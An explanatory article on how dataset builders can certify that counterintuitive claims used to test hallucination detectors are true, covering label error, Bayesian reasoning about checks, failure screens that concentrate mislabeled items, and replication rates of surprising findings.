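# Certifying that counterintuitive claims in evaluation datasets are true

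## What does it mean to certify a surprising claim as true?

Large language models sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that are false or unsupported by the available evidence. Researchers call these hallucinations, and a detector is any method that labels a model's statement as hallucinated or not. Some detectors measure how uncertain a model is about its own wording, while others read the model's internal activations or pass the statement to a second model to judge. Developers test a detector by running it on statements whose truth they already know and counting its mistakes. One demanding test uses counterintuitive claims, which are statements that most people in a named audience, or most models, would judge false before seeing the evidence. If every statement in the test set is true but sounds false, every flag is a mistake, and a detector that reacts to implausibility instead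 of falsehood will make many mistakes.

Hallucination detectors may rely on shortcuts instead of recognising truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes SAPLMA, a detector that works from model activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it predicted some property correlated with truth, such as being true and containing no negation, rather than truth itself. Its accuracy fell to chance when the test sentences were negative. People take shortcuts too. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), some students said they recognise a hallucination when a response is "illogical" or "doesn't make sense", which may lead them to catch errors that contradict their expectations but accept errors that match their beliefs. A few users surveyed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) also said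 they use intuition and common sense to detect hallucinations.

There is gravity on the International Space Station, even though astronauts float there. NASA's *What is Microgravity?* says many people mistakenly think there is no gravity in space. About 250 miles up, Earth's gravitational field still has 88.8 percent of its surface strength. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked a human participant whether the station has gravity for *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of questions that some people answer falsely. The participant wrote that Earth's field extends into space and pulls on the station and everyone inside it, but that the station's trajectory "cancels out the effect of gravity" and leaves them weightless. GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained to classify answers as true or false, marked this answer false.

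Lin and colleagues count the verdict as an error, which they attribute to GPT-judge's poor handling of the answer's length and qualifications, not to the answer's surprising content. But a strict physicist could object to "cancels out", because the station is in free fall and nothing cancels the pull of gravity. The verdict is wrong if the answer deserves the label "true", but right, whatever the reason for it, if that one loose phrase makes the answer false. The same verdict can therefore be scored as a success or a failure of the detector, depending on the label.

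### Labels and verdicts

The dataset builder assigns each statement in a test set a label, and the detector returns a verdict on it. There are four possible combinations of label and verdict.

| | Detector flags the statement | Detector passes the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled true** | False positive | Correct pass |
| **Labelled false** | Correct detection | Miss |

The false-positive rate, F, is the share of true statements that a detector flags, and the detection rate, T, is the share of false statements that it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect T but the worst possible F. A detector that flags nothing would get a perfect score on a dataset made up only of surprising truths, so a dataset for comparing detectors also needs false statements.

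F and T are defined by whether statements are actually true, but the table sorts statements by label. The label error rate, e, is the share of items labelled true that are actually false. These items are in the top row of the table but belong in the bottom row, so when a detector correctly flags one, that counts as a false positive. The resulting error in the measured rate depends on e, F and T.

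### Truth and certification

Certification is the documented procedure a dataset builder uses to accept a claim as true. It may require a link to a source, a proof, or the agreement of several experts. The label records that the claim passed, but the procedure can accept false claims and reject true ones.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines "true" as correct under its annotation protocol, not according to an outside oracle. One annotator labelled 900 model answers under that protocol, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. They disagreed on 29. Because there were only two possible labels, one annotator must be wrong in each disagreement. Their agreement on the other 271 doesn't prove those labels right, because two people can make the same mistake.

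A procedure also needs a standard of truth to apply. Lin and colleagues accept a claim only if it states "the literal truth about the real world". Claims that hold only within a tradition or belief system, such as that Libras have friendly personalities, count as false. They add that true factual claims usually have reliable, publicly available evidence behind them, and they compare their standard with those of scientific articles and Wikipedia. To deal with partial truth, their evaluators chose among 13 verbal labels, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or above counts as truthful. For example, the claim that a smashed mirror "will shatter into a million pieces" is "mostly true" and scores 0.9.

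This definition covers both literal truth and public evidence, and a claim can have one without the other. The definition allows for this gap with the word "usually". A certification procedure only ever examines the evidence. The benchmark also counts an answer such as "No comment" as truthful, because it avoids asserting anything false. That convention makes sense for scoring models, but it does not carry over to a set of certified claims, because a refusal contains no claim to certify.

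Other standards in use are unsuitable for a test set of surprising claims. CommonClaim, a dataset of 20,000 machine-written statements, has labels of true, false or neither "according to human common knowledge", as *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes it. Counterintuitive truths contradict common knowledge, so annotators who follow that standard would tend to reject them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) instead counts a statement as true if the model's internal knowledge gives it enough support, and as neither true nor false if that knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. This suits a study of what a model has learned, but if used for certification it would label facts absent from the model's knowledge as "neither" and facts the model has learned wrongly as false.

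### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

Many benchmarks store a short reference answer for each question and label answers by comparing them with it. This makes it easy to confuse two criteria that Valjakka and colleagues separate. Reference faithfulness requires that the stored reference support every claim in the answer. Factual correctness requires that no claim contradict the reference and that no specific, checkable claim be false.

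The two criteria, faithfulness to the reference answer and factual correctness, agree on most answers. If the question asks for the capital of France and the stored answer is "Paris", then "Lyon" fails both, and so does "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is wrong. The criteria disagree when a correct answer says more than the reference. Suppose the stored answer to the space-station question is only "Yes, there is gravity", and a model replies that there is, at nearly nine-tenths of its strength on the ground. The reply is factually correct but unfaithful to the reference, which doesn't include the strength of gravity. That added detail is also the most surprising part of the reply.

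The choice of criterion has a large effect. Valjakka and colleagues had several language models judge the same 900 answers, first with instructions that defined a hallucination as any claim the reference did not support, then with instructions that separated claims the reference contradicted from claims it did not mention. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the human annotator had accepted under the first instructions, and 76 under the second. The count for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell much less, from 84 to 54. The first instructions told the judges to use no outside knowledge, so GPT-5.4 was largely following them, and the human labels came from one person. Still, elaborations in the answers seem to have caused much of the flagging. When the researchers cut them and had the answers judged again under a faithfulness instruction, the share of correct answers flagged fell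 from 52.9 to 23.2 percent.

If a builder takes labels from such a judge, true statements end up in the bottom row of the table, and a detector that passes them appears to have missed a hallucination. Labeling a false claim true is the more serious error for a set of certified truths. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination benchmarks, that a statement can be supported by its designated source and still conflict with what is known about the world. A builder who checks claims only against a stored text will label a false claim true whenever the text is wrong, which raises e.

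Faithfulness is still the natural criterion for summaries, which should contain only what the original contains, and for descriptions of pictures. Annotators for *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of image descriptions, were told to mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture showed a generic tropical beach, even though the beach may well be in Thailand. A false-positive rate therefore has no meaning apart from the criterion behind the labels, and Belikova and Rykov accordingly treat a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. A test built on surprising truths needs factual correctness as its criterion.

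### Four kinds of claim

What a certification procedure has to examine depends on what makes the claim true. Four kinds of claim call for different evidence.

Provable claims follow from definitions and axioms, as in mathematics and logic. In a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is above one half, provided that all 365 days are equally likely and the birthdays are independent. Most people expect that it would take a much larger group. The chance that all 23 birthdays differ is the product of the chances that each successive person avoids every earlier birthday, 364/365 × 363/365 × … × 343/365, which is about 0.493. The chance of at least one match is therefore about 0.507. Anyone can redo the calculation, and no later discovery will change it. The dataset builder mainly needs to keep the assumptions in the claim, because the proof depends on them.

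Recorded claims concern dates, texts, laws and events, and a document or archive can settle them. For example, driving barefoot is legal in Texas, although GPT-3 gave the opposite answer when Lin and colleagues tested it. The evidence is the state's traffic law on a given date. Showing that no law forbids something requires a search of the whole code, or a statement from an authority that has searched it, whereas a single passage is enough to show that something is forbidden.

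Measured claims give the value of a physical quantity, such as the strength of gravity at 250 miles. Instruments and satellite orbits establish that value within a margin of error, which affects how the claim should be worded. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance from Earth's centre, so with an average radius of 3,959 miles the expected strength is (3,959/4,209)², or about 88.5 percent of its surface strength, slightly below NASA's figure. "Nearly nine-tenths" fits both figures. A strict checker could dispute "88.8 percent", and the extra precision doesn't make the claim more surprising.

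The remaining claims are generalised from samples, meaning that a study examines some cases and draws a conclusion about many more. Most medical and social findings belong here. So does a result from Lin and colleagues, who found that larger language models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, although performance usually improves with size. In one family, the model with 6 billion parameters gave true answers to 26.8 percent of the questions and the model with 125 million to 43.6 percent. Among the largest of the newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which were trained differently, truthfulness rose with size. Further samples settle claims of this kind, and in this case the newer models narrowed the original finding.

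Which kind a claim belongs to depends on its wording. "Larger language models are less truthful" generalises from a sample, and results from later models contradicted it. "In tests published in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful" reports what a paper found, so a builder can certify it by checking the paper, and it remains true. Rewriting a claim this way makes it much easier to certify, but the new claim asserts less. If a detector accepts it, that shows only that the detector accepts a report about a study.

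### Surprising to whom

How surprising a claim is depends on the audience, although its truth does not. Many people are surprised to learn that there is gravity on the space station, but a physicist is not. Models differ from people and from one another in what surprises them, depending on when their training data end and whether they can look things up.

In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture. ChatGPT answered that it had not happened, although nobody following the news that day still doubted it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that this version's training data ended in September 2024. But when researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack, it searched the web and answered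 correctly. CJR therefore attributes the failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search, and not simply to old data.

That Maduro was captured is a recorded claim, and court records are the kind of evidence that settles it. *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (Dirga, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty in New York. Many of the images of the arrest that spread online were AI-generated. A dataset builder who relied on one of these fakes would have labeled the claim correctly, but on worthless evidence, and the same method would have certified a false claim just as readily.

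Each item in a dataset of counterintuitive claims needs two separate checks. The first uses evidence about the world to establish that the claim is true. The second establishes that the claim is counterintuitive to a particular group of people or models at a particular date, by testing them before showing them the evidence. The second check goes out of date faster, because a claim that models got wrong in 2021 may be familiar to later models even though it is still true.

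## Why are surprising claims harder to label correctly?

The number of false claims that pass certification depends on both the quality of the check and the number of false candidates to begin with. Surprising claims often come from pools with many false candidates, and dataset builders can make this worse by keeping only the claims that models get wrong.

### Low starting probability

Suppose a builder collects N candidate claims, and a share p of them is true. A check, such as an expert reading the evidence, passes a share a of the true claims and a share b of the false ones. Then N × p × a true claims pass, together with N × (1 − p) × b false claims. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a claim which passed is true:

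posterior odds = p/(1 − p) × a/b = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' theorem written in odds. The prior odds describe the pool before the check, and the likelihood ratio measures how well the check separates true claims from false ones.

Suppose a check passes 95 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 19. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are true, 855 true claims and 5 false ones pass, so 0.6 percent of the accepted claims are false. If only 100 are true, 95 true claims and 45 false ones pass, so 32 percent of the accepted claims are false. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but the label error rate, e, is more than fifty times higher in the second.

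A builder who wants only 1 percent of accepted claims to be false needs posterior odds of 99 to 1. If 90 percent of the candidate claims are true, a check with a likelihood ratio of 11 is enough. If only 10 percent are true, the ratio has to be 891, so a check that passes 95 percent of true claims can pass only about one in 940 false ones. Few single reviewers are likely to be that reliable, which is a good reason to combine checks.

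If the checks are independent, meaning that a false claim that has passed one is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the next, their likelihood ratios multiply. When 10 percent of the claims are true to begin with, two such checks give odds of 361 to 9, so about 97.6 percent of the claims that pass both are true. Three give odds of 6,859 to 9, or about 99.9 percent, but they also reject 14 percent of the true claims. A dataset doesn't need every surprising truth, so a builder can usually accept this loss, although the dataset becomes less surprising if the rejected truths are the most surprising ones.

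In practice, checks of the same claim are rarely independent. Two reviewers may rely on the same faulty textbook, or two language models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Suppose a shared error explains half of the 45 false claims that passed the first check, and that each check on its own passes 5 percent of false claims. That half will also pass every later check, so only about 80 percent of the claims accepted after two checks are true. A third check lowers the figure slightly, because it removes almost no false claims but rejects another 5 percent of the true ones.

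| Checks passed | Start 90% true, independent checks | Start 10% true, independent checks | Start 10% true, half of the false passes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 99.4% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Two | 99.97% | 97.6% | 79.6% |
| Three | 99.998% | 99.9% | 79.2% |

*Share of the accepted claims that are true.*

Dataset builders gain more from checking a claim in a different way than from repeating the same kind of check. For example, if one textbook says that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, a second textbook adds little support, because its author may have copied the first. A computer simulation of many groups of 23 people is a better second check because it is unlikely to repeat a mistake in the textbook's algebra.

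### Surprise to laypeople and to experts

In the formula, p is the share of true claims in the pool, so it depends on where the builder found the claims, and public disbelief does not lower it. If the builder took claims like the one about gravity on the space station from physics textbooks, 99 percent of them might be true, and a starting probability of 10 percent would be too pessimistic.

A claim that surprises non-specialists is usually no more likely to be false if it can be proved, looked up or measured and specialists settled it long ago. Claims generalised from samples are different because they may surprise specialists too, and findings that surprise specialists are less likely to hold up when tested with new data. The risk also depends on the source. Viral posts and lists of amazing facts are selected for astonishment, and an invented fact can be as astonishing as its author likes.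 A pool of claims from such a source could easily be mostly false, even if they sound no stranger than those in a physics textbook.

Claims that surprise laypeople are also harder to label correctly when laypeople do the checking. Suppose reviewers share the popular misconceptions and reject half of the surprising truths, while still passing 5 percent of the false claims. The likelihood ratio drops from 19 to 10, and if only 10 percent of the claims submitted for review are true, 47 percent of the accepted claims are false. Raising the ratio requires evidence that distinguishes true claims from false ones. If reviewers just become equally harsher on both, the two pass rates fall by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change.

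When capable language models rate a claim as false, their answer is harder to dismiss than a layperson's disbelief, because the models can draw on much of what specialists have written. If every leading model rates a claim as false, the claim may be a surprising truth that they all get wrong, or it may be false and mislabeled as true.

### What a failure screen keeps

A failure screen keeps only the items that models get wrong. Builders use one because a benchmark that every model passes cannot rank the models. TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written exam questions, both used one. For a set of surprising truths, a screen also looks like a convenient test of surprise, since it keeps claims that are labelled true but that models judged false.

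The screen scores the models against the stored label, so it keeps both true claims that the models get wrong and false claims mislabeled "true" that the models get right.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on photographs. ImageNet labels each of its images with one of 1,000 classes, and two research groups have independently had people relabel its 50,000 validation images. In the newer relabeling, ReImageNet, annotators started from scratch and drew a box around each noticeable object. Guo counted a label as wrong if no boxed object belonged to the class it named, and set aside the 2 percent of images whose annotators were unsure. He then ran 103 public classifiers on the images and simulated hundreds of screens, which required anywhere from one classifier to dozens to fail on an image.

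Of all the images, 11.1 percent had a wrong label. One standard classifier got about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28 percent of those had a wrong label. The strictest screen kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels got wrong, and 61 percent of these had a wrong label. Roughly speaking, each time a screen halved the number of remaining images, the share with wrong labels grew by a factor of 1.4. Guo calls this error enrichment.

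The size of the effect follows from counting. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the screen, and f the share of all images that survive. In a set of N images, N × π × c wrongly labelled images survive, out of N × f survivors in total. The share of survivors with a wrong label, θ, is therefore

θ = πc/f

Bayes' theorem applies again, with survival in place of the check. For the strictest screen, π is 0.111, f is 0.038 and θ is 0.61. Solving for c gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, so about 21 percent of the wrongly labelled images survived. The survival rate for correctly labelled images is (1 − θ) × f / (1 − π), or 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, which is under 2 percent. The screen removed most of the wrongly labelled images, but they were still about twelve times as likely to survive as the correctly labelled ones.

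That ratio matters when a builder certifies claims before screening them. If the screen favoured false claims by the same factor of twelve, it would raise the label error rate of a certified set from 1 percent to about 11 percent. Nobody has measured the factor for certified claims, so this example only illustrates how much screening could raise the error rate.

Screening for hard items can concentrate label errors even in a cleaner dataset. Guo counts only 0.8 percent of the test labels as wrong in CIFAR-10, a simpler image collection. The strictest screens built from his most accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of these were mislabelled. Guo suggests that few correctly labelled images remain because these classifiers rarely get them wrong. If so, the concentration of errors may get worse as models improve, because better models solve more of the hard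 items but still fail the items with wrong labels.

Some of the correctly labelled images that survived were not hard either. Of the images that survived the strictest screen and had a clear verdict, 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could fail by naming a different one. In only 11 percent, the image showed a single object with the right label and none of the 66 classifiers named any class present. These are the images a dataset builder hopes to find. A claim with two reasonable readings could likewise survive a screen because models judged it on the other reading.

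### How far the image result reaches

The 61 percent figure depends partly on what counts as a wrong label. In the older relabeling, ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the label is right for 86 percent of the images. Under ReaL, 15.7 percent of all images have wrong labels, compared with 69 percent of the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong. Both relabelings find wrong labels much more common among these hard images, even though they disagree about many individual images.

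A published benchmark may nevertheless escape the effect. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong, from which people then selected clear images of single objects. One annotator relabelled 200 of these images for Guo, marked 60 as unclear, and found wrong labels on 10 percent of the other 140, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 16 percent. That is no higher than ImageNet's own 11.1 percent, so Guo found no measurable increase in label errors. The evidence is thin, because the error rate across all 200 images could be anywhere from 7 percent, if all the unclear images were labelled correctly, to 37 percent, if none were.

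Guo replayed part of ImageNet-A's automatic screen on ordinary ImageNet images, without the manual selection, and the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5 to 24.1 percent. ImageNet-A's later manual selection may therefore have removed many of the errors, although the replay used different images and doesn't prove this. The screen also limited the classifier to 200 classes, and Guo found that this restriction makes a screen look stricter than it is.

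Image labels also differ from factual claims. A person can usually check a label such as "mushroom" by looking at the photograph, but checking a factual claim requires evidence from outside the item. Factual claims usually have two possible labels instead of 1,000. The formula still holds for claims, because it only counts survivors, but the values of π, c and f could be very different. Guo mentions a companion manuscript in preparation on the answer keys of text benchmarks, but it does not seem to have appeared.

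### Evidence from text

The closest measurement for text comes from medicine. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve language models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, and all twelve disagreed with the answer key on 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models gave the same answer. One question asked whether the Barthel index, a score used in assessing stroke patients, is adequate alone as a measure of outcome. The key's answer is yes and all twelve models answered no, but their agreement doesn't show whether the models or the key is right.

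The researchers then had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys without seeing the twelve models' answers or knowing which questions those models had missed. A second reviewer tried to defend each key the auditor rejected, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

| Questions | Audited | Objections that stood | Key judged plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
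| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) | 4 |
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 (61%) | 18 |

The pattern looks like enrichment, but the 61 percent is not the same measure as Guo's, and the match is a coincidence. Only 18 of the 65 objections were to plainly wrong keys. One was to an outdated key, and the other 46 were to questions that were ambiguous or had an equally defensible alternative answer. If only plainly wrong keys count as errors, the error rate among the missed questions is about 17 percent.

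The auditor may also share mistakes with the models whose failures it examined, because they learned from overlapping text. When they all make the same mistake, the auditor would tend to reject a correct key, and the audit would report enrichment that isn't there. No clinician reviewed the disputed keys, so Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the questions as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

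In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and the benchmarks' graders rejected 250 of its answers. Physics doctoral students reviewed these 250 cases and found that in 143 the question had a wrong reference answer or a defective problem statement. In another 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer, often because the model had written the formula in a different but equivalent form. Only the remaining 12 were mistakes by the model.

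One of the defective questions concerns a mass on a spring that moves against resistance. At a certain level of resistance, called critical damping, the mass settles as fast as it can without swinging past its resting position. The question is whether less resistance could ever bring it back to that position sooner. The reference answer is no, which sounds like the familiar textbook rule. The model gave the less intuitive but correct answer, yes, because a mass with less resistance can reach the position sooner and then swing past it. If a builder had turned the reference answer into a claim labelled true, a failure screen would have kept the claim because the model disagreed with it.

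The 57 percent defect rate among the physics questions that the model failed is alarming, but it doesn't show that failed questions are more likely to be defective, because nobody audited the 252 questions that the model passed. The defect rate may have been high across the whole benchmark. For a separate benchmark in condensed matter physics, the experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them, and found defects in 30.

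The evidence from programming has the same gap. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 software-repair tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them, but the report gives no rate for the tasks that the model did solve. The report does show how a screen that keeps the items models fail can miss a faulty one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. If a model has memorised a wrong answer key, it will pass the item, and the screen will discard it.

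Models can consistently miss a question even when its answer key is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed the multiple-choice questions that at most one model answered correctly and found two wrong keys, both in the same high-school exam. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to questions that the models had not seen. This is a small counterexample, since the study had only 73 multiple-choice questions, but it shows that screening for questions that models miss can also find hard questions.

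People who clean datasets use model answers to find faulty questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong et al. flagged questions with unusual patterns of model answers and sent them to experts for review. Across nine widely used benchmarks, the experts found problems in up to 84 percent of the flagged questions. A benchmark builder who keeps the questions that models fail may therefore be keeping many faulty ones.

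A dataset builder can still select items that models get wrong if qualified people then recheck the labels using evidence independent of the models' verdicts. Guo tried this with 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. He kept only the 444 images that, according to two relabelings, showed the labelled class and nothing else. The 36 classifiers not used in the selection scored 22 percent on all 5,735 images and 44 percent on the 444 verified ones. Much of the apparent difficulty had come from bad labels, but the verified images were still hard.

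## How often do published surprising findings turn out to be wrong?

A dataset builder who collects findings from journals needs a realistic estimate of p, the share of candidate claims that are true. For claims generalised from samples, the best evidence comes from replications, which test earlier findings with new data. Replication projects report very different failure rates because they sampled different findings and defined failure differently. Few recorded whether anyone found the original results surprising.

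### The SCORE replications

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. The study was part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, to develop automated measures of confidence in published research. Every claim was a positive result, meaning a reported difference or relationship, usually a statistically significant one. By the usual threshold, a result is significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no effect.

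The project began with 3,900 papers drawn at random from a larger set of journals, of which 1,500 became eligible for replication. Teams then chose papers they had the expertise and resources to test, so the final set is not a random sample. They started work on 198 papers and finished 164. This selection could bias the result in either direction. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* surveyed researchers who had run replications, and 62 said doubt about the original finding had motivated them. Findings chosen out of doubt would probably fail unusually often. But teams also favour studies that are cheap to repeat, and nobody knows whether those are more or less reliable than expensive ones.

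The teams used the original materials when they could, and reviewers checked each plan before the work began. The samples were large enough to give the median replication a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as big as the one first reported.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 49.2 to 60.9) produced a significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 98 showed no significant effect, and 24 showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The researchers also counted by paper, so each claim from a paper with three tested claims counted as a third of a point. By that count, 49.3 percent of papers replicated, with an interval from 43.8 to 54.7. The figure for claims is higher because papers with several tested claims did better on average.

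The effects were also smaller in the replications. The researchers expressed most effects as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The median r was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The square of r is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the typical original finding accounted for about 6 percent of the variation and the typical replication for 1 percent.

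Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project tested only positive results. A study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to reach significance than one that underestimates it, and a repeat is unlikely to overestimate the effect as much. But the project's own selection can explain only part of the drop. In a subsample of 200 papers, about 90 percent of all reported results were significant, so admitting only significant results excluded few. Much of the filtering may have happened earlier, when authors and journals decided what to publish.

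Success rates by field ranged from 42.5 percent of papers in economics to 63.1 percent in education. But education had only 13 papers, and differences this large could easily arise by chance, so a dataset builder can't use these results to treat one field as safer than another.

### Thirteen definitions of success

A significant result with the same pattern as the original is one definition of a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied twelve other definitions to the same studies and found success rates ranging from 28.6 to 74.8 percent of papers, with a median of 49.3 percent. Several of these definitions use a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 percent of the time.

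| Definition | A replication succeeds if | Successful papers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | The original and new data, pooled, give a significant effect in the original direction | 114.5 of 153 (75%) |
| Small telescopes | The new data do not rule out an effect that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 108.8 of 157 (69%) |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | The pooled data give at least moderate evidence against there being no effect | 90.3 of 153 (59%) |
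| Prediction interval | The new effect lies in the range to expect from the original, given the sampling error in both | 78.4 of 153 (51%) |
| Subjective interpretation | The replication team or the project coordinators judge that it succeeded | 78.4 of 153 (51%) |
| Replication Bayes factor | The new data fit an effect like the original better than no effect | 75.8 of 153 (50%) |
| Significance and pattern | The new result is significant and has the original pattern | 80.8 of 164 (49%) |
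| Sceptical p-value | The new data conflict with the view of a sceptic whom the original study just failed to convince | 64.2 of 132 (49%) |
| Correspondence test | The two effects are equivalent or differ only trivially | 48.4 of 108 (45%) |
| Sum of p-values | The one-sided p-values of the two studies add up to less than 0.035 | 55.9 of 133 (42%) |
| Original interval | The new effect lies within the original study's confidence interval | 60.6 of 157 (39%) |
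| Bayes factor | The new data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 55.7 of 157 (35%) |
| Replication interval | The original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval | 44.8 of 157 (29%) |

*Counts are fractional because papers with several claims count once. Not every definition suited every study.*

The most generous definition of a successful replication pools the old and new data. Every original result was positive, which biases the pooled result toward a positive finding, so it is not an independent test. The strictest definition requires the new data to be consistent with the original estimate. A replication can fail this test even if it finds a clear effect in the right direction, because the effect may be much smaller, or even larger, than the original.

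The definition a builder needs depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose a study reports that a training exercise improves recall by 30 percent. If the dataset's claim says only that the exercise improves recall, the natural test is whether the new result is significant and in the same direction, and about half of the papers passed it. If the claim includes the 30 percent, the original figure has to fit the new data, and fewer than a third of the papers passed that test. Copying an effect size from an abstract therefore makes the claim more likely to be false.

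The replicators' opinions add little to the significance test. The two correlated at 0.98, so most replicators seem to have applied that test.

### What a failed replication can show

Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication does not mean that the original claim was wrong. The new study may miss a real effect by chance, or the team may make a mistake. The two studies may also differ in an important way that nobody noticed. For example, a team repeating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus has to decide whether to use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus produced the effect, and the team may not know that.

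Even these high-powered replications can often miss a real but modest effect, because the researchers calculated power for effects of the original size. A study of about 330 people has a 99.6 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but only a 44 percent chance if the true correlation is 0.10. With 545 people, the median sample in these replications, the chance of detecting the smaller correlation is still only about 65 percent.

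This makes it impossible to read the share of false claims directly from the replication rate. A replication is a check like any other, with pass rates a for true claims and b for false ones, so its overall success rate, R, is

R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Solving for the share of true claims gives

p = (R − b) / (a − b)

With a 5 percent threshold, a replication of a false claim has a 2.5 percent chance of producing a significant result in the original direction, so b is 0.025. If a, the chance that a replication of a true claim succeeds, is 0.95, SCORE's success rate of 0.551 across 274 replications implies that about 43 percent of the claims were false. If a is only 0.65, because many true effects are smaller than first reported, the same success rate implies that about 16 percent were false.

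Even this calculation is too simple, because some of the effects probably run opposite to the claim, at least in the new setting. If the false claims all involved effects of exactly zero, chance would produce significant results in the opposite direction for at most about 7 of the 274 claims, but the teams found 24.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Of these, 97 had reported positive results. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have replicated, but only 35 (36 percent) did. This gap is evidence that many of the failures were not just small effects narrowly missed. Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology.

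When no effect exists, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real but small effects would produce more low p-values, with many just above 0.05. The p-values of the failed psychology replications were spread almost evenly, with a slight excess of low values. This suggests that the replications missed at least one real effect, but low power alone is unlikely to explain all the failures.

*Pandora's Box*, a commentary that draws on this project and two others in economics and general science, adds that effects averaged close to zero in the failed replications and about 75 percent of their original size in the successful ones. Sorting studies by significance exaggerates this contrast, because real effects that a replication happens to underestimate are more likely to count as failures.

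A successful replication does not prove a claim true either. If both studies use the same faulty questionnaire or overlook the same alternative explanation, they can support the same wrong conclusion. Replication mainly shows that the result is reliable, which is only part of what is needed to establish a causal claim.

### Does surprise predict failure?

Members of the psychology project also rated how surprising each original finding was. They were researchers in the field, so their ratings measure surprise to specialists, which matters more for p than surprise to the public. Open Science Collaboration found a correlation of −0.244 between this rating and a significant replication. More surprising findings replicated less often, but the relationship is weak. The strength of the original evidence predicted the outcome somewhat better, with correlations of −0.327 for the original p-value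 and 0.304 for the original effect size. The researchers compared 13 characteristics, including surprise, with five measures of success, so some correlations of this size could have appeared by chance.

*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) reanalysed the same 100 replications. Its model predicted success from rated surprise, the citations of the paper and its first author, and the prestige of that author's institution. Only surprise was fairly strongly related to the outcome, with a coefficient of −0.663 (95 percent interval −1.225 to −0.121). In this model, each one-unit increase in surprise multiplies the odds of replication by about 0.52 (interval 0.29 to 0.89), so a 50 percent chance of replicating would fall to about 34 percent.

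The interval excludes zero, which suggests a relationship, but the Bayes factor for surprise was 1/1.58. The Bayes factor compares how well models with and without a relationship predicted the data, and here the model without one did slightly better. Dougherty and Horne treat values between 1/3 and 3 as uninformative, so by their standard this one doesn't establish whether there is a relationship.

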